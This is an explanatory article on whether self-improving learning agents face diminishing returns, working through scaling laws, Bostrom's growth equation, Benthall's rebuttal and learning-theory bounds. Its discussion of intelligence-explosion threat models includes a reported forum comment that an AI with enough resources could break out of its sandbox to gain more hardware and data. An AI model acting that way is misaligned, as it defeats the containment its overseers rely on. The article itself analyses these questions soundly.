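# Diminishing returns in self-improving learning agents: the limits set by compute and data

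## What is a bounded self-improving agent, and what counts as diminishing returns?

A self-improving learning agent is a program that learns from data to make better predictions and can also change the way it learns. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and so could build a successor smarter than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers later gave Good's argument a full philosophical analysis in *The Singularity*. Sebastian Benthall and others have replied that each further gain is harder for such an agent to make, because computing time and data run short. Whether they are right depends a good deal on the meanings of "self-improving", "bounded" and "diminishing returns", which people use loosely.

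Self-improvement is a lasting change that an agent makes to its own parameters, code, learning rule or training data and that improves its performance by some stated measure. An agent that corrects a draft answer and then forgets the correction has improved only the answer. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) calls this local improvement, as opposed to persistent adaptation. The agent can be a laboratory in which AI systems, human researchers and automated tests work together, as well as a single program that rewrites its own source code. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), improvement is recursive when the gains of one cycle add to the capacity for further gains, and using AI in the research does not by itself show that this is happening.

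### What bounds the agent

A bounded agent has finite computing time, memory and data. Every physical agent is bounded, but much of the theory of self-improvement ignores this. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) describes a system designed around these limits. The paper adopts the AI researcher Pei Wang's "assumption of insufficient knowledge and resources", under which intelligence is the ability to adapt while short of both. On this assumption, an agent can be expected to do its best but not to behave optimally. The paper lists processor power, time, memory, inputs and knowledge as natural bounds. The designers also impose bounds of their own, requiring the system to respect a mission and forbidding it ever to rewrite certain parts of itself, such as the part that manages its motivations.

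Their architecture has a large pool of small cause-and-effect rules, each of which predicts one thing from another, and a scheduler that gives computing time to whichever jobs currently seem most valuable. When a prediction fails, or a goal succeeds unexpectedly, the system builds new candidate rules from what it has just observed. New rules start with low reliability, and the system discards any that predict badly. They contrast this with the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by their co-author Jürgen Schmidhuber, which rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. They think searching for such proofs probably takes too much computation to be practical, so they settle for keeping the best rules available.

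Nivel and colleagues tested a prototype by letting it watch two people in an interview and then take over either role. It needed about two and a half minutes of observation for a simple task, moving blocks around a table on request. For a conversation about recycling, with a vocabulary of 100 words, it needed about 20 hours, or some 480 times as long. They found no errors in the videos of either task afterwards, though the people in the simple one were two of the system's developers. Nivel and colleagues say it is too early to claim that the approach scales.

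The second task was harder, and the authors attribute the jump from minutes to hours to the number of possible sentences. Diminishing returns concern successive units of effort on the *same* measure, so a jump between different tasks doesn't demonstrate them. The prototype's learning method is more relevant, because it learns only from surprises and so has fewer chances to learn as its predictions improve.

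### What the agent can change

The most limited change an agent can make to itself is to its parameters, the numbers inside a trained model. A language model that trains on its own graded answers changes these numbers but not the procedure for updating them, which its programmers set. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) distinguishes this from changes to the scaffolding, meaning the code, prompts and tools around the model.

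An agent can also change its learning method, including which data it trains on, how it updates its parameters, and what it stores for later. It can even change how it searches for better methods, for instance by rewriting the code that analyzes past failures and selects what to try next. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) points out that many systems that rewrite their own code still use a fixed procedure to generate and evaluate the rewrites.

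These changes are easy to confuse from outside because each may raise the agent's score. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) proposes a way to tell them apart. The test for a better learning method is to compare learners trained with the old and new methods from the same starting point and with the same budget. The test for a better improver is to give it the same record of failures with and without its acquired knowledge, then compare the methods it produces. Without equal budgets, an agent that has only used more compute can be mistaken for one that has found a better way to learn.

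*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of roughly this kind. The system combines a task agent, which does the work, with a meta agent, which rewrites the code of both. The underlying language model stays frozen. In a control version, the original meta agent does all the rewriting and never changes. After 100 rounds, the median score for predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper rose from 0.0 to 0.71 with the editable meta agent and stayed at 0.0 with the fixed one. On designing reward functions for a simulated robot, the editable version rose from 0.06 to 0.37, while the fixed one reached 0.21.

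Part of this gain came from learning the required format, since the starting score of 0.0 was due to wrongly formatted answers. When Zhang and colleagues tailored an older system's fixed improvement procedure by hand to each task, the system scored 0.59 and 0.35, which is not significantly different from the editable version. The experiment therefore shows that an editable improvement procedure beats a poor fixed one, but not that it beats a good one. They also say that they have not established self-accelerating improvement.

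*RSI-Env* (2026) describes a self-improving system by its parameters, surrounding code, stored records and resources, but lets the improver edit only the parameters and the code. The paper takes the computing infrastructure as given, so the agent can learn to use its compute better but cannot increase the amount it has.

### Loss, and the part of it that no agent can remove

Telling whether gains are shrinking requires a way to measure them. The usual one is loss, a number that shows how wrong an agent's predictions are. Lower is better.

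Take a town where it rains on 30% of the mornings that look a certain way: same cloud, same wind, same pressure. The best possible forecast for such a morning is a 30% chance of rain. Now score each forecast by the probability $p$ that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and charge $-\log_2 p$ bits. A confident forecast costs little when it comes true and a lot when it does not. The best forecaster pays on average

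$$-0.3\log_2 0.3 - 0.7\log_2 0.7 \approx 0.88 \text{ bits}.$$

That 0.88 is the irreducible loss, which even the best possible predictor has because the outcome is partly random given what anyone can observe. A forecaster who says 50% every time has a loss of 1 bit, and one who says 40% has a loss of 0.91. Their excess loss, the loss minus the irreducible part, is therefore 0.12 and 0.03 bits. Only the excess can be reduced. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) describes an omniscient algorithm that still has a positive loss when the data are random. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives the exact split for this kind of loss: the irreducible part is the entropy of the outcome given the observations, and the excess is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the forecast distribution is from the true one.

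The floor depends on what the agent can observe. Suppose the town buys a radar, and the radar splits those mornings into two equally common groups, one with a 5% chance of rain and one with 55%. The best forecaster's average loss falls to 0.64 bits, even though the weather hasn't changed. So an agent that gets a new kind of observation can lower the floor, while an agent with fixed inputs can only reduce the excess above it.

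With real data, nobody knows the floor in advance. Researchers estimate it by fitting a curve to measured losses and finding the level the curve approaches as it flattens. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues did this for images, video and mathematics problems in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), but they could not get a meaningful estimate for natural language even from the largest models of that time. Any claim that a model has removed half of its excess loss therefore depends partly on a guess about the floor.

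### The arithmetic of a power law

The curves that researchers fit are mostly power laws. With $L$ for loss, $L_\infty$ for irreducible loss and $C$ for compute,

$$L(C) - L_\infty = a\,C^{-\alpha}.$$

The constant $a$ sets the scale, and the positive exponent $\alpha$ sets how steeply excess loss falls. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) uses the same form with different letters.

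If the agent spends $k$ times as much compute, its excess loss becomes $a(kC)^{-\alpha}$, which is $k^{-\alpha}$ times what it was. To halve the excess loss, set $k^{-\alpha} = 1/2$. This gives

$$k = 2^{1/\alpha}.$$

A halving takes 4 times the compute for $\alpha = 0.5$ and 1,024 times for $\alpha = 0.1$. This factor doesn't depend on $a$ or $C$, so it is the same for every halving, wherever the agent starts. But each halving requires more additional compute than the last. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and a starting budget of one unit of compute, the next 3 units remove half of the excess loss, the next 12 remove a quarter of the original amount, and the next 48 remove an eighth. Each step therefore removes an eighth as much loss per unit of compute as the step before it.

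Small exponents make this brutal. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, takes the exponent of about 0.05 from OpenAI's 2020 study of language models and works out that halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. (That study fitted a power law to the whole loss, without subtracting a floor.)

### Shrinking returns, ceilings and slowdowns

Strictly, diminishing returns means that each further unit of compute, data or effort removes less excess loss than the one before. Every power law with a positive exponent has this property. People also use the phrase to mean that there is a ceiling no amount of compute will get the agent past, or that progress slows from year to year, but neither claim follows from shrinking returns per unit.

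Shrinking gains can add up to either a limited or an unlimited total. Chalmers gives the example of a 10% rise in intelligence that leads to only a 5% rise in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Those gains never compound to more than about 21%, however many generations follow. If generation number $n$ instead gains 10% divided by $n$ (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, and so on), the gains still shrink every time, but the total grows without limit. Even so, a doubling takes more than 600 generations, so the absence of a ceiling can matter little in practice.

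Prediction can improve only until an agent has removed all of its excess loss, which is the loss above an irreducible floor. If loss follows a power law in compute, the agent approaches this floor without reaching it. A finite amount of compute is enough to reach any target above the floor, but no amount is enough to go below it. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* applies this limit to tasks with a subjective component that no extra context can resolve, and the only remedy it offers is to redefine the task. The method of improvement can also set a limit. Zhang and colleagues argue that a fixed improver can take a system only as far as the improver's design allows.

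To express returns in calendar time, we need to know how fast compute grows. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 each year since 2020. Suppose this growth continues, $\alpha = 0.1$, and we start with one unit of compute and an excess loss of 1.

| Year | Compute | Excess loss | Share removed that year | Removed per added unit of compute |
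|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.000 | | |
| 1 | 5 | 0.851 | 15% | 0.037 |
| 2 | 25 | 0.725 | 15% | 0.0063 |
| 3 | 125 | 0.617 | 15% | 0.0011 |
| 4 | 625 | 0.525 | 15% | 0.00018 |

The return on a unit of compute falls almost sixfold every year, but the excess loss still shrinks by 15% every year, halving every 4.3 years, because exponential growth in compute exactly offsets the power law.

The absolute drop in loss does get smaller, from 0.149 in the first year to 0.092 in the fourth. The drops in any quantity that falls towards a floor must eventually shrink, because equal drops would take it below the floor. If we instead measure accuracy as the reciprocal of excess loss, much as Forethought's essay does with total loss, accuracy grows by 17% a year over the same four years, with a larger absolute gain each year. Whether these data show progress slowing therefore depends on the scale.

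Readers do conflate these claims. Ord's essay concludes that AI progress is impressive as a function of time but not as a function of resources. A reader writing on the forum LessWrong, in *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series*, took the essay to mean that progress will stall fairly soon unless something new turns up, such as models that speed up AI research. That may turn out to be correct, but inferring it from the exponent also requires an assumption about the supply of compute.

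A slowdown in compute growth is plausible. Longer training runs have contributed about a third of the scaling since 2018, and Epoch AI expects them to reach their economic limit of about nine months around 2027, which could slow compute growth unless developers compensate with more chips. The leading laboratories have also been expanding faster than the world's stock of AI chips. Epoch AI notes that once they hold a much larger share of that stock, their growth will depend more directly on how fast the industry makes chips. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter currently grows about 2.5 times a year. If training compute grew at that rate, with the same exponent of 0.1, excess loss would halve every 7.6 years instead of every 4.3. If training runs instead grew by a constant 4 units a year, as they do in the first year of the table, the first halving would take about 256 years.

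## Why would early self-improvements be easy and later ones hard?

A power law describes shrinking returns but doesn't explain them. One explanation is that a learning agent has only a few ways to predict better, and soon uses up the ones that need no outside help. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) makes this argument against Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which warned that a machine of roughly human intelligence could improve itself until it far surpassed humans, probably within years and possibly within days. Another explanation, which Benthall mentions in passing, is that an agent has to search for its improvements and finds the easy ones first.

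### Bostrom's growth equation

Bostrom models the growth of a system's intelligence $I$ as

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}.$$

Optimization power, $O$, is the effort that goes into making the system more intelligent. Recalcitrance, $R$, is the effort each unit of improvement takes. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, describes the equation as true by definition. Some value of $R$ will fit any growth rate, so the equation predicts something only once someone specifies how $O$ and $R$ change as $I$ grows.

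Bostrom expects $O$ to rise. A system near human level attracts money and researchers, and beyond a point he calls crossover, most of the improvement comes from the system itself. A useful tool can still be far from crossover. The reading group gives the example of Google making its search engine 10% faster to use. If Google's staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, they save 0.05% of their time, so their next improvements come only 1.0005 times as fast.

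Benthall writes optimization power as $O = \alpha_o I + \beta_o$, where $\alpha_o I$ is the system's own contribution and $\beta_o$ is that of outsiders such as a team of researchers. If recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially, and this is the "intelligence explosion" of Bostrom's argument. Benthall then lets recalcitrance rise with intelligence too:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{\alpha_o I + \beta_o}{\alpha_r I + \beta_r}.$$

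He doesn't put numbers into either version, but it is easy to do. Start from $I = 1$ with $O = 0.1I + 0.1$. If $R$ stays at 1, the solution is $I = 2e^{0.1t} - 1$, which reaches about 296 at $t = 50$. If instead $R = 0.1I + 1$, separating the variables gives

$$(I - 1) + 9\ln\frac{I+1}{2} = t,$$

and $I$ reaches only about 27 at $t = 50$. By $t = 100$ the gap is enormous, about 44,000 against 69. Growth in the second case becomes linear, because the rate can never exceed $\alpha_o/\alpha_r$, which is 1 here.

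Benthall says that the growth rate approaches this limit from below. It does so here, rising from 0.18 at the start to 0.76 at $t = 50$, so growth keeps speeding up even though each unit of intelligence takes more effort than the last. But the rate approaches the limit from below only when $\alpha_o\beta_r$ is greater than $\alpha_r\beta_o$. If outsiders contribute 2 instead of 0.1, the rate starts at 1.9 and falls towards 1. An agent that gets a lot of help early on therefore slows down towards linear growth, while one that gets little help speeds up towards it.

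Benthall also says, wrongly, that Bostrom never mentions the possibility of rising recalcitrance. According to *Superintelligence 6*, Bostrom expects the internet's contribution to collective intelligence to get harder to improve as people use up the easy gains, and he expects simulated human brains to reach diminishing returns eventually. But he thinks recalcitrance could be low for AI around human level, because a single missing insight might make everything else work, a machine could quickly read what humans have written, and its owners could buy it far more hardware.

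A commenter in the reading group doubted that such easy gains would still be available by then. Reading the internet and buying more computers don't require human-level intelligence, so developers would probably have done both before reaching it. This is a good objection to those two examples, but it doesn't apply to the missing insight. The summary also lists the steps that a fast takeoff requires, including the premise that recalcitrance won't grow much between crossover and superintelligence. Benthall mainly disagrees with Bostrom about this premise.

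### Four ways to predict better

Benthall looks at prediction to find out how recalcitrance behaves. Many of the skills that worry Bostrom, such as hacking and social manipulation, consist partly of predicting what a computer network or a person will do. Benthall proposes that getting more intelligent in any domain, including self-improvement, partly means predicting better in it. So if prediction is very hard to improve, an agent can't set off an intelligence explosion alone.

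He models the predicting agent with Bayes' theorem:

$$P(H \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(D)}.$$

$H$ is a hypothesis about the world and $D$ is the data. The prior, $P(H)$, is the probability that the agent gives the hypothesis before it sees the data. The agent multiplies this by the probability of the data if the hypothesis were true, then divides by the overall probability of the data. The result is the probability it should give the hypothesis afterwards. Benthall finds four things that such an agent could improve:

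| Factor | Bound on performance | Recalcitrance |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of computation | A perfect update | Infinite at the limit |
| Speed | The hardware's limit | Infinite at the limit |
| Prior | The true prior | Infinite, since the agent cannot alter it |
| Data | None | Unknown |

Accuracy can improve because most programs only approximate the update formula. An agent could inspect its own code and find a closer approximation, but it can't do better than computing the update exactly. It could also look for faster algorithms and keep those that do well on benchmarks, until it reaches the maximum speed of its hardware.

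A prior is better when it gives more probability to the process that generates the data, or to something close to it. Benthall defines the prior as whatever the agent assumes without having learned it from data. The agent therefore has no grounds for changing its prior and could improve it only by luck.

The remaining limit is data, which an agent can't collect by thinking. It has to interact with the world, and the time and resources this takes depend on the world. More data can also make a prediction worse if the sample is biased, even when the prediction is computed perfectly.

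Benthall concludes that self-modification alone can improve an agent only so far, and that better prediction depends mainly on faster hardware and better data from outside. If these get harder to find as the agent grows, recalcitrance rises and growth is no longer explosive. He admits that his argument does not decisively rule out an explosion, although he presents it in his subtitle as a refutation of Bostrom.

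The entry for data needs a qualification, because any one kind of data can reduce an agent's loss only as far as the irreducible loss, even if the agent can collect unlimited amounts of it. To get below that, the agent needs a new kind of observation, such as the town's radar readings.

### Searching for improvements

Benthall suggests that some improvements are much harder to discover than others, so a system would collect the "low hanging fruit" first. He doesn't develop the idea, but the mathematics of record-breaking makes it precise.

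Suppose an agent tries out candidate changes to itself, one at a time. Each candidate's score is an independent draw from the same distribution, and the agent adopts a candidate only if it beats every earlier one. Any of the first $n$ candidates is equally likely to be the best of them, so the $n$th is the best so far with probability $1/n$. *Extremes and Records* (2019) adds up these probabilities to get the average number of records in $N$ trials:

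$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{N} \approx \ln N + 0.58.$$

Ten trials yield about 2.9 improvements on average, counting the first candidate, which has nothing to beat. A thousand trials yield about 7.5, and a million yield about 14.4. An agent that has made $n$ trials has an even chance of finding another improvement in the next $n$, so it must keep doubling its total number of trials to keep those odds. *Records in stochastic processes* (2012) reports that the mean time to reach a given later record is infinite, because extremely long waits are common enough to dominate the average.

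These counts are the same for every continuous distribution, as *Record occurrence and record values in daily and monthly temperatures* (2012) explains. The size of the improvements is another matter. Here is the expected score of the best candidate for three distributions, all of which produce equally many improvements:

| Distribution of scores | After 10 trials | After 1,000 | After 1,000,000 |
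|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.91 | 0.999 | 0.999999 |
| Exponential with mean 1 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 14.4 |
| Pareto with exponent 2 (very high scores are fairly common) | 5.7 | 56 | 1,772 |

Only the uniform distribution has an upper limit. With the exponential distribution, each new record beats the previous one by the same amount on average, but records become rarer. With the Pareto distribution, each record is double the previous one on average, so later improvements are larger than early ones.

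Even then, each further trial is worth less than the one before. Let $F(x)$ be the probability that a candidate scores below $x$. After $n$ trials, the expected gain from one more is

$$\int F(x)^n\,\bigl(1 - F(x)\bigr)\,dx.$$

$F(x)$ is never more than 1, so raising $n$ makes this expression smaller. The result holds for any distribution with a finite mean and nonzero spread, with or without a ceiling, so it is probably the cleanest argument for diminishing returns in self-improvement.

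Improvements become rarer only if the agent never gets better at searching. If it instead runs as many trials each month as in all earlier months together, its chance of an improvement stays at one half every month. Each trial is still less likely to succeed than the one before, but the growing number of trials compensates, much as growth in compute can offset a power law.

The agent might also propose better candidates as it goes. The temperature paper treats this as a series with a linear drift, in which the whole distribution shifts steadily. The calculation is simple for the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. If the average candidate improves with every trial by 1% of the distribution's scale (its measure of spread), the chance of a record levels off at about 1% instead of falling towards zero. A million trials then yield about 10,000 improvements, compared with 14 without the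 drift.

The argument therefore depends on whether the agent can keep getting better at proposing candidates. A better search method is itself an improvement that the agent has to find. If it draws search methods from a fixed pool, records become rarer there too, and the upward drift slows. An agent that builds each candidate from its best version so far may do better, because one good change can make others possible. The record model excludes this by treating each candidate as a fresh draw.

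### A limit, but where?

When Benthall announced his paper, *Don't Fear the Reaper*, on LessWrong, several commenters thought he had answered the wrong question. One replied that he had shown that algorithmic improvement has an upper bound, which few people dispute, but not that the bound is anywhere near human ability. If it is far above human level, an intelligence explosion could happen before the bound limits further improvement.

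This objection is correct, and Benthall's own growth model shows how much it matters. If recalcitrance rises a hundred times more slowly than in the earlier example, so that $R = 0.001I + 1$, and everything else stays the same, growth still becomes linear in the end. But the growth rate approaches 100 per unit of time instead of 1, and at $t = 50$ intelligence has reached about 235, much closer to the 296 of the explosion than to the 27 of the original example. Linear growth, which Benthall calls a case with no explosion, can therefore look very much like one for a long time.

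Another commenter agreed that Benthall had overclaimed but thought he was right that recalcitrance has to scale with the system's current capability rather than stay constant. The commenter also observed that mold in a fridge and a nuclear explosion both look exponential at first and then level off, at vastly different scales. This concession supports Benthall against any model with constant recalcitrance, but it does not show where AI would level off.

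A third commenter said the argument requires recalcitrance to increase "at least linearly" with intelligence over the range that matters. This is somewhat too strict. Suppose optimization power is $0.1I$, where $I$ is intelligence and starts at 1. At $t = 50$, intelligence reaches 148 if recalcitrance is constant at 1, about 12 if it equals the square root of $I$, and 6 if it equals $I$. Square-root recalcitrance rises much more slowly than linearly, but it still reduces growth from exponential to quadratic. A linear rise is needed only to stop growth from accelerating at all.

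All of these figures depend on the scale for $I$, and Benthall complains that Bostrom never provides one. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* asked whether a computer that can calculate twice as many square roots is twice as intelligent, or more intelligent by a fixed amount because it can forecast the weather a few days further ahead. Claims about how fast recalcitrance rises mean little without a specified scale, because the choice changes the conclusion. If $I$ grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly, so the same history is explosive on one scale and steady on the other.

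In another reply on LessWrong, a user accepts that each kind of self-improvement levels off but argues that this doesn't matter much, because an AI could improve itself at about 30 levels, including hardware, learning and code. A fivefold gain at each would multiply to $5^{30}$, or nearly $10^{21}$. This assumes that the gains are independent and multiply, which is doubtful because a faster program, for instance, may still have to wait for data. Even if all the gains acted like extra compute, a $10^{21}$-fold increase would reduce excess loss by a factor of only about 125 under a power law with an exponent of 0.1.

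Some commenters questioned the restriction to an agent working alone, because an AI with enough hardware and data to break out of its sandbox could get more of both. One said that everyone already took this need for outside resources for granted. The commenter who asked for a linear rise agreed that strictly limiting access to data would slow an explosion, but noted that an AI with internet access would have far more data than it could process in any reasonable time. These objections are compatible with Benthall's thesis, because he says himself that data and hardware must come from outside. But they weaken the inference from there to "no explosion", which requires data and hardware to be hard to get, and Benthall only supposes that they might be.

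### Can an agent improve its prior?

Benthall claims that an agent can never improve its prior. The same commenter objected that agents learn good priors, either from experience or by optimization without new data, rather than being "accidentally gifted" with them.

Suppose a factory makes only one-sided coins. Half always land heads and half always land tails, but the agent doesn't know this. It starts out 99% confident that the coins' biases vary, with every bias equally likely, and only 1% confident that all the coins are one-sided. It tosses each coin ten times and gets ten identical results. A particular run, ten heads for example, has a probability of 1/2 if the coins are all one-sided and 1/11 if their biases vary. Each coin therefore multiplies the odds that they are all one-sided by 5.5. After five coins, the agent is 98% sure that they are.

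When the agent is given a sixth coin, it can predict the rest of the tosses almost perfectly after seeing just one. At the start, it would have given only about a two-thirds chance that the second toss would match the first. In practical terms, its prior for new coins has improved a great deal, because experience with other coins has given it a better inductive bias (the assumptions that decide how it generalizes from few data).

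Benthall could reply that the agent learned this from data, so the gain belongs under data, not the prior. By his definition he would be right, because the agent's original assumptions, including the 1%, never changed. Had the agent started at zero instead of 1%, no number of coins would have taught it the truth, because Bayes' theorem never raises a probability of zero. Data therefore can't overcome a prior probability of zero, but that is a much narrower limit than "the prior" suggests.

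Data collected for one task can reduce the data needed for another, so an agent that learns how to learn can keep improving at new tasks with a fixed supply of data for each. These gains also shrink. In the factory, the fifth coin took the agent from about 90% to 98%, and the fiftieth would teach it almost nothing. The agent would need a factory with a different regularity to gain as much again from learned assumptions.

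An ideal Bayesian agent can't improve by the commenter's other route, optimization without new data, because it has already drawn every conclusion that its data support. A bounded agent still has conclusions left to draw, since even a small problem can have too many hypotheses to check. Ten yes-or-no inputs have 1,024 combinations, and there are $2^{1024}$ (about $10^{308}$) different rules for assigning a yes or no to each. No physical computer could check these one by one, so the agent has to rely on shortcuts, and it can find better ones by thinking for longer about data it already has. The same commenter made a similar point about the accuracy of computation, arguing that intelligence consists largely of finding good approximations when data and memory are short. A perfect update limits what an agent can learn from its data, but on a sizeable problem the agent may be so far from that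 limit that it hardly restricts it.

Neither Benthall nor his critics say how quickly improvement gets harder. His table shows where each kind of improvement must stop, but not how much excess loss an agent removes before that point or what resources that takes. Bayes' theorem doesn't determine whether recalcitrance rises by 0.1 or by 0.001 for each unit of intelligence, and in his model that is the difference between a result of 27 and one of 235. Settling the question requires measuring how many examples it takes to halve the excess loss, how much compute a better algorithm saves, and how quickly good research ideas get harder to find.

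## How much can an agent learn from a limited amount of data?

The number of examples an agent needs to halve its excess loss depends on what it is trying to learn and what it assumes beforehand. In the usual setting of statistical learning theory, each halving takes about four times as much data in the worst case. An agent can need less data than this if it starts with the right assumptions or chooses its own examples, but rewriting itself is not enough.

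### Probably approximately correct learning

The standard framework is PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct". *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) traces it to work by Vapnik and Chervonenkis in 1974 and by Valiant in 1984. A learner receives labeled examples drawn independently from an unknown distribution. From a set of predictors called the hypothesis class, it must choose one whose error rate on new examples is within $\varepsilon$ of the best in the class. It only has to succeed with probability $1-\delta$, because any sample can be unrepresentative by chance. The sample complexity is the smallest number of examples with which some learner can meet both targets for every distribution.

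The number of examples an agent needs depends on the capacity of its hypothesis class, the set of rules it can learn. The usual measure of capacity is the VC dimension $d$, the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Rules that label points "no" below some threshold and "yes" above it have a VC dimension of 1, because they can label a single point either way but can never label the lower of two points "yes" and the higher one "no". Linear rules that weigh 99 inputs have a VC dimension of 100.

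If some hypothesis in the class is perfect, the learner needs about

$$\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

examples, a bound that *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (2015) established. If no hypothesis is perfect, because the labels are noisy or the class is too simple, it needs about

$$\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

which *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* (2026) gives as the optimum. Here are both for $d = 100$, leaving out constants and the $\delta$ term:

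| Excess error | Examples, if some hypothesis is perfect | Examples, if none is |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.05 | 2,000 | 40,000 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

In the last column, going from 0.1 to 0.05 takes 6,000 extra examples per percentage point, while going from 0.05 to 0.01 takes 240,000.

Even when a perfect hypothesis is available, later gains take more data because the remaining mistakes concern rare cases. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves the lower bound with a distribution that has one very common point and $d$ rare ones, which share a probability of $4\varepsilon$. The rare points' labels are independent, so the learner can only guess the ones it hasn't seen. For $d = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, each rare point appears on average once in 2,500 examples. To reach 1% error, the learner has to see about half of the rare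 points, which takes about 1,700 examples. For a target of 0.5%, the rare points in the proof are half as common, so the learner needs twice as many examples.

The square in the other formula comes from noise in the measured error rates. Suppose two hypotheses have true error rates of 30% and 31%. On 100 examples, each measured rate typically differs from the true one by 4.6 percentage points, much more than the one-point gap between the hypotheses. It takes about 2,100 examples to reduce this noise to one point, and four times as many, 8,400, to reduce it to half a point.

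Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, cover both cases and everything in between with one formula. If the best hypothesis in the class has error rate $L^*$, their learner's excess error after $n$ examples is at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{L^* d}{n}} + \frac{d}{n},$$

again without constants and the $\delta$ term. No learner can improve on this in the worst case by more than a constant factor. The second term is larger until $n$ reaches $d/L^*$, and the first is larger after that. With $d = 100$ and $L^* = 0.01$, the formula gives:

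| Examples | Excess error | Reduction from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.132 | |
| 10,000 | 0.020 | 6.6-fold |
| 100,000 | 0.0042 | 4.8-fold |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0011 | 3.8-fold |

The exponent drops from close to 1 towards 1/2 as the agent moves from learning the pattern to averaging out the noise. With an ordinary power law, every number in the last column would be the same. This is probably the closest that learning theory comes to proving that the first improvements take little data and the later ones take much more.

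The formula describes the shape of the curve but is useless for estimating its height. The constant in the proof is $2 \cdot 10^8$, so with $d = 100$ an agent would need 20 billion examples before the theorem guaranteed an excess error below 1, which is already the maximum for any error rate.

### Smooth functions of many variables

The VC bounds concern yes-or-no labels. An agent that predicts a number, such as tomorrow's temperature, may have nothing to go on except that the answer varies smoothly with its inputs. *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network regression* (2025) gives the best possible worst-case rate, which the statistician Charles Stone found in 1982. With $D$ input variables and a function that is smooth to degree $p$ (roughly, the number of derivatives it has), the squared error of the estimate falls as

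$$n^{-2p/(2p+D)}.$$

For $p = 2$ and a single input, the exponent is 4/5, so halving the error takes 2.4 times the data. With 20 inputs, the exponent is only 1/6, so halving the error takes $2^6 = 64$ times the data. Halving it three times takes 13 times the data with one input and 262,144 times with 20. Smoothness only lets an agent generalize to nearby points, and with many inputs, few data points are close to any new one. Splitting each of 20 inputs into just "high" and "low" produces more than a million combinations.

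The right assumption can remove most of this slowdown. If the function is a sum of 20 smooth functions, each depending on one input, the exponent goes back up to 4/5 however many inputs there are, as *Factor Augmented Sparse Throughput Deep ReLU Neural Networks for High Dimensional Regression* (2022) explains. Neural networks can adapt to this kind of hidden structure without having it specified in advance. But *Deep Nonparametric Regression on Approximate Manifolds* (2021) points out that they still learn at the slow rate when the problem has no such structure.

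### What an agent gains by changing its assumptions

An agent that can modify itself can switch to another hypothesis class. Suppose it can choose between a simple class with a VC dimension of 10, whose best hypothesis has an error rate of 0.20, and a rich class with a VC dimension of 1,000, whose best hypothesis has an error rate of 0.10. If the learner's error exceeds the best in its class by about $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the VC dimension and $n$ is the number of examples, then with 10,000 examples the error rate is 0.23 for the simple class and 0.42 for the rich one. With a million examples, it is 0.20 for the simple class and 0.13 for the rich one. The two are equal at about 81,000 examples. An agent that switches from the simple class to the rich one around then has the lower of the two error rates throughout, and its error starts falling faster again just as the simple class's error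 is leveling off.

Self-modification can lower the floor that a particular hypothesis class imposes, but it can't beat the lower bound for the class that contains the truth. If the truth could be any hypothesis in a class with a VC dimension of 100, the bound of roughly $d/\varepsilon$ examples applies to every possible learner, including those that use randomness or pick predictors from outside the class. It also applies to a program that rewrites itself as examples come in, because however often its code changes, the program is still a single procedure that turns examples into a predictor.

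The agent could assume that the truth lies in some subclass with a VC dimension of 10. If the assumption is correct, the agent needs about a tenth of the data, but otherwise its error can't fall below the lowest that the subclass allows. Any good reason for the assumption needs a source, such as earlier tasks that resemble the new one, as with the factory's one-sided coins.

### No free lunch

According to the "no free lunch" theorem, every learning algorithm mislabels exactly half of the inputs it hasn't seen, on average over all possible ways of labeling the inputs yes or no, with each labeling given equal weight. People sometimes cite the theorem as proof that all learning algorithms are equally good, but it only covers this equally weighted average.

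*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates this with eight kinds of oatmeal, each hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not. A learner that has tasted six kinds must predict whether each of the other two is tasty. There are four possible combinations of tasty and not tasty for those two kinds. Whatever the learner predicts, it is right about both kinds in one combination, only one kind in two combinations, and neither kind in the fourth.

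This result depends entirely on the equal weights, because they make the six bowls completely uninformative about the other two. Sterkenburg and Grünwald say that using equal weights amounts to assuming learning is impossible. They draw the more modest conclusion that any procedure that takes in only data must have a bias, so none can succeed everywhere.

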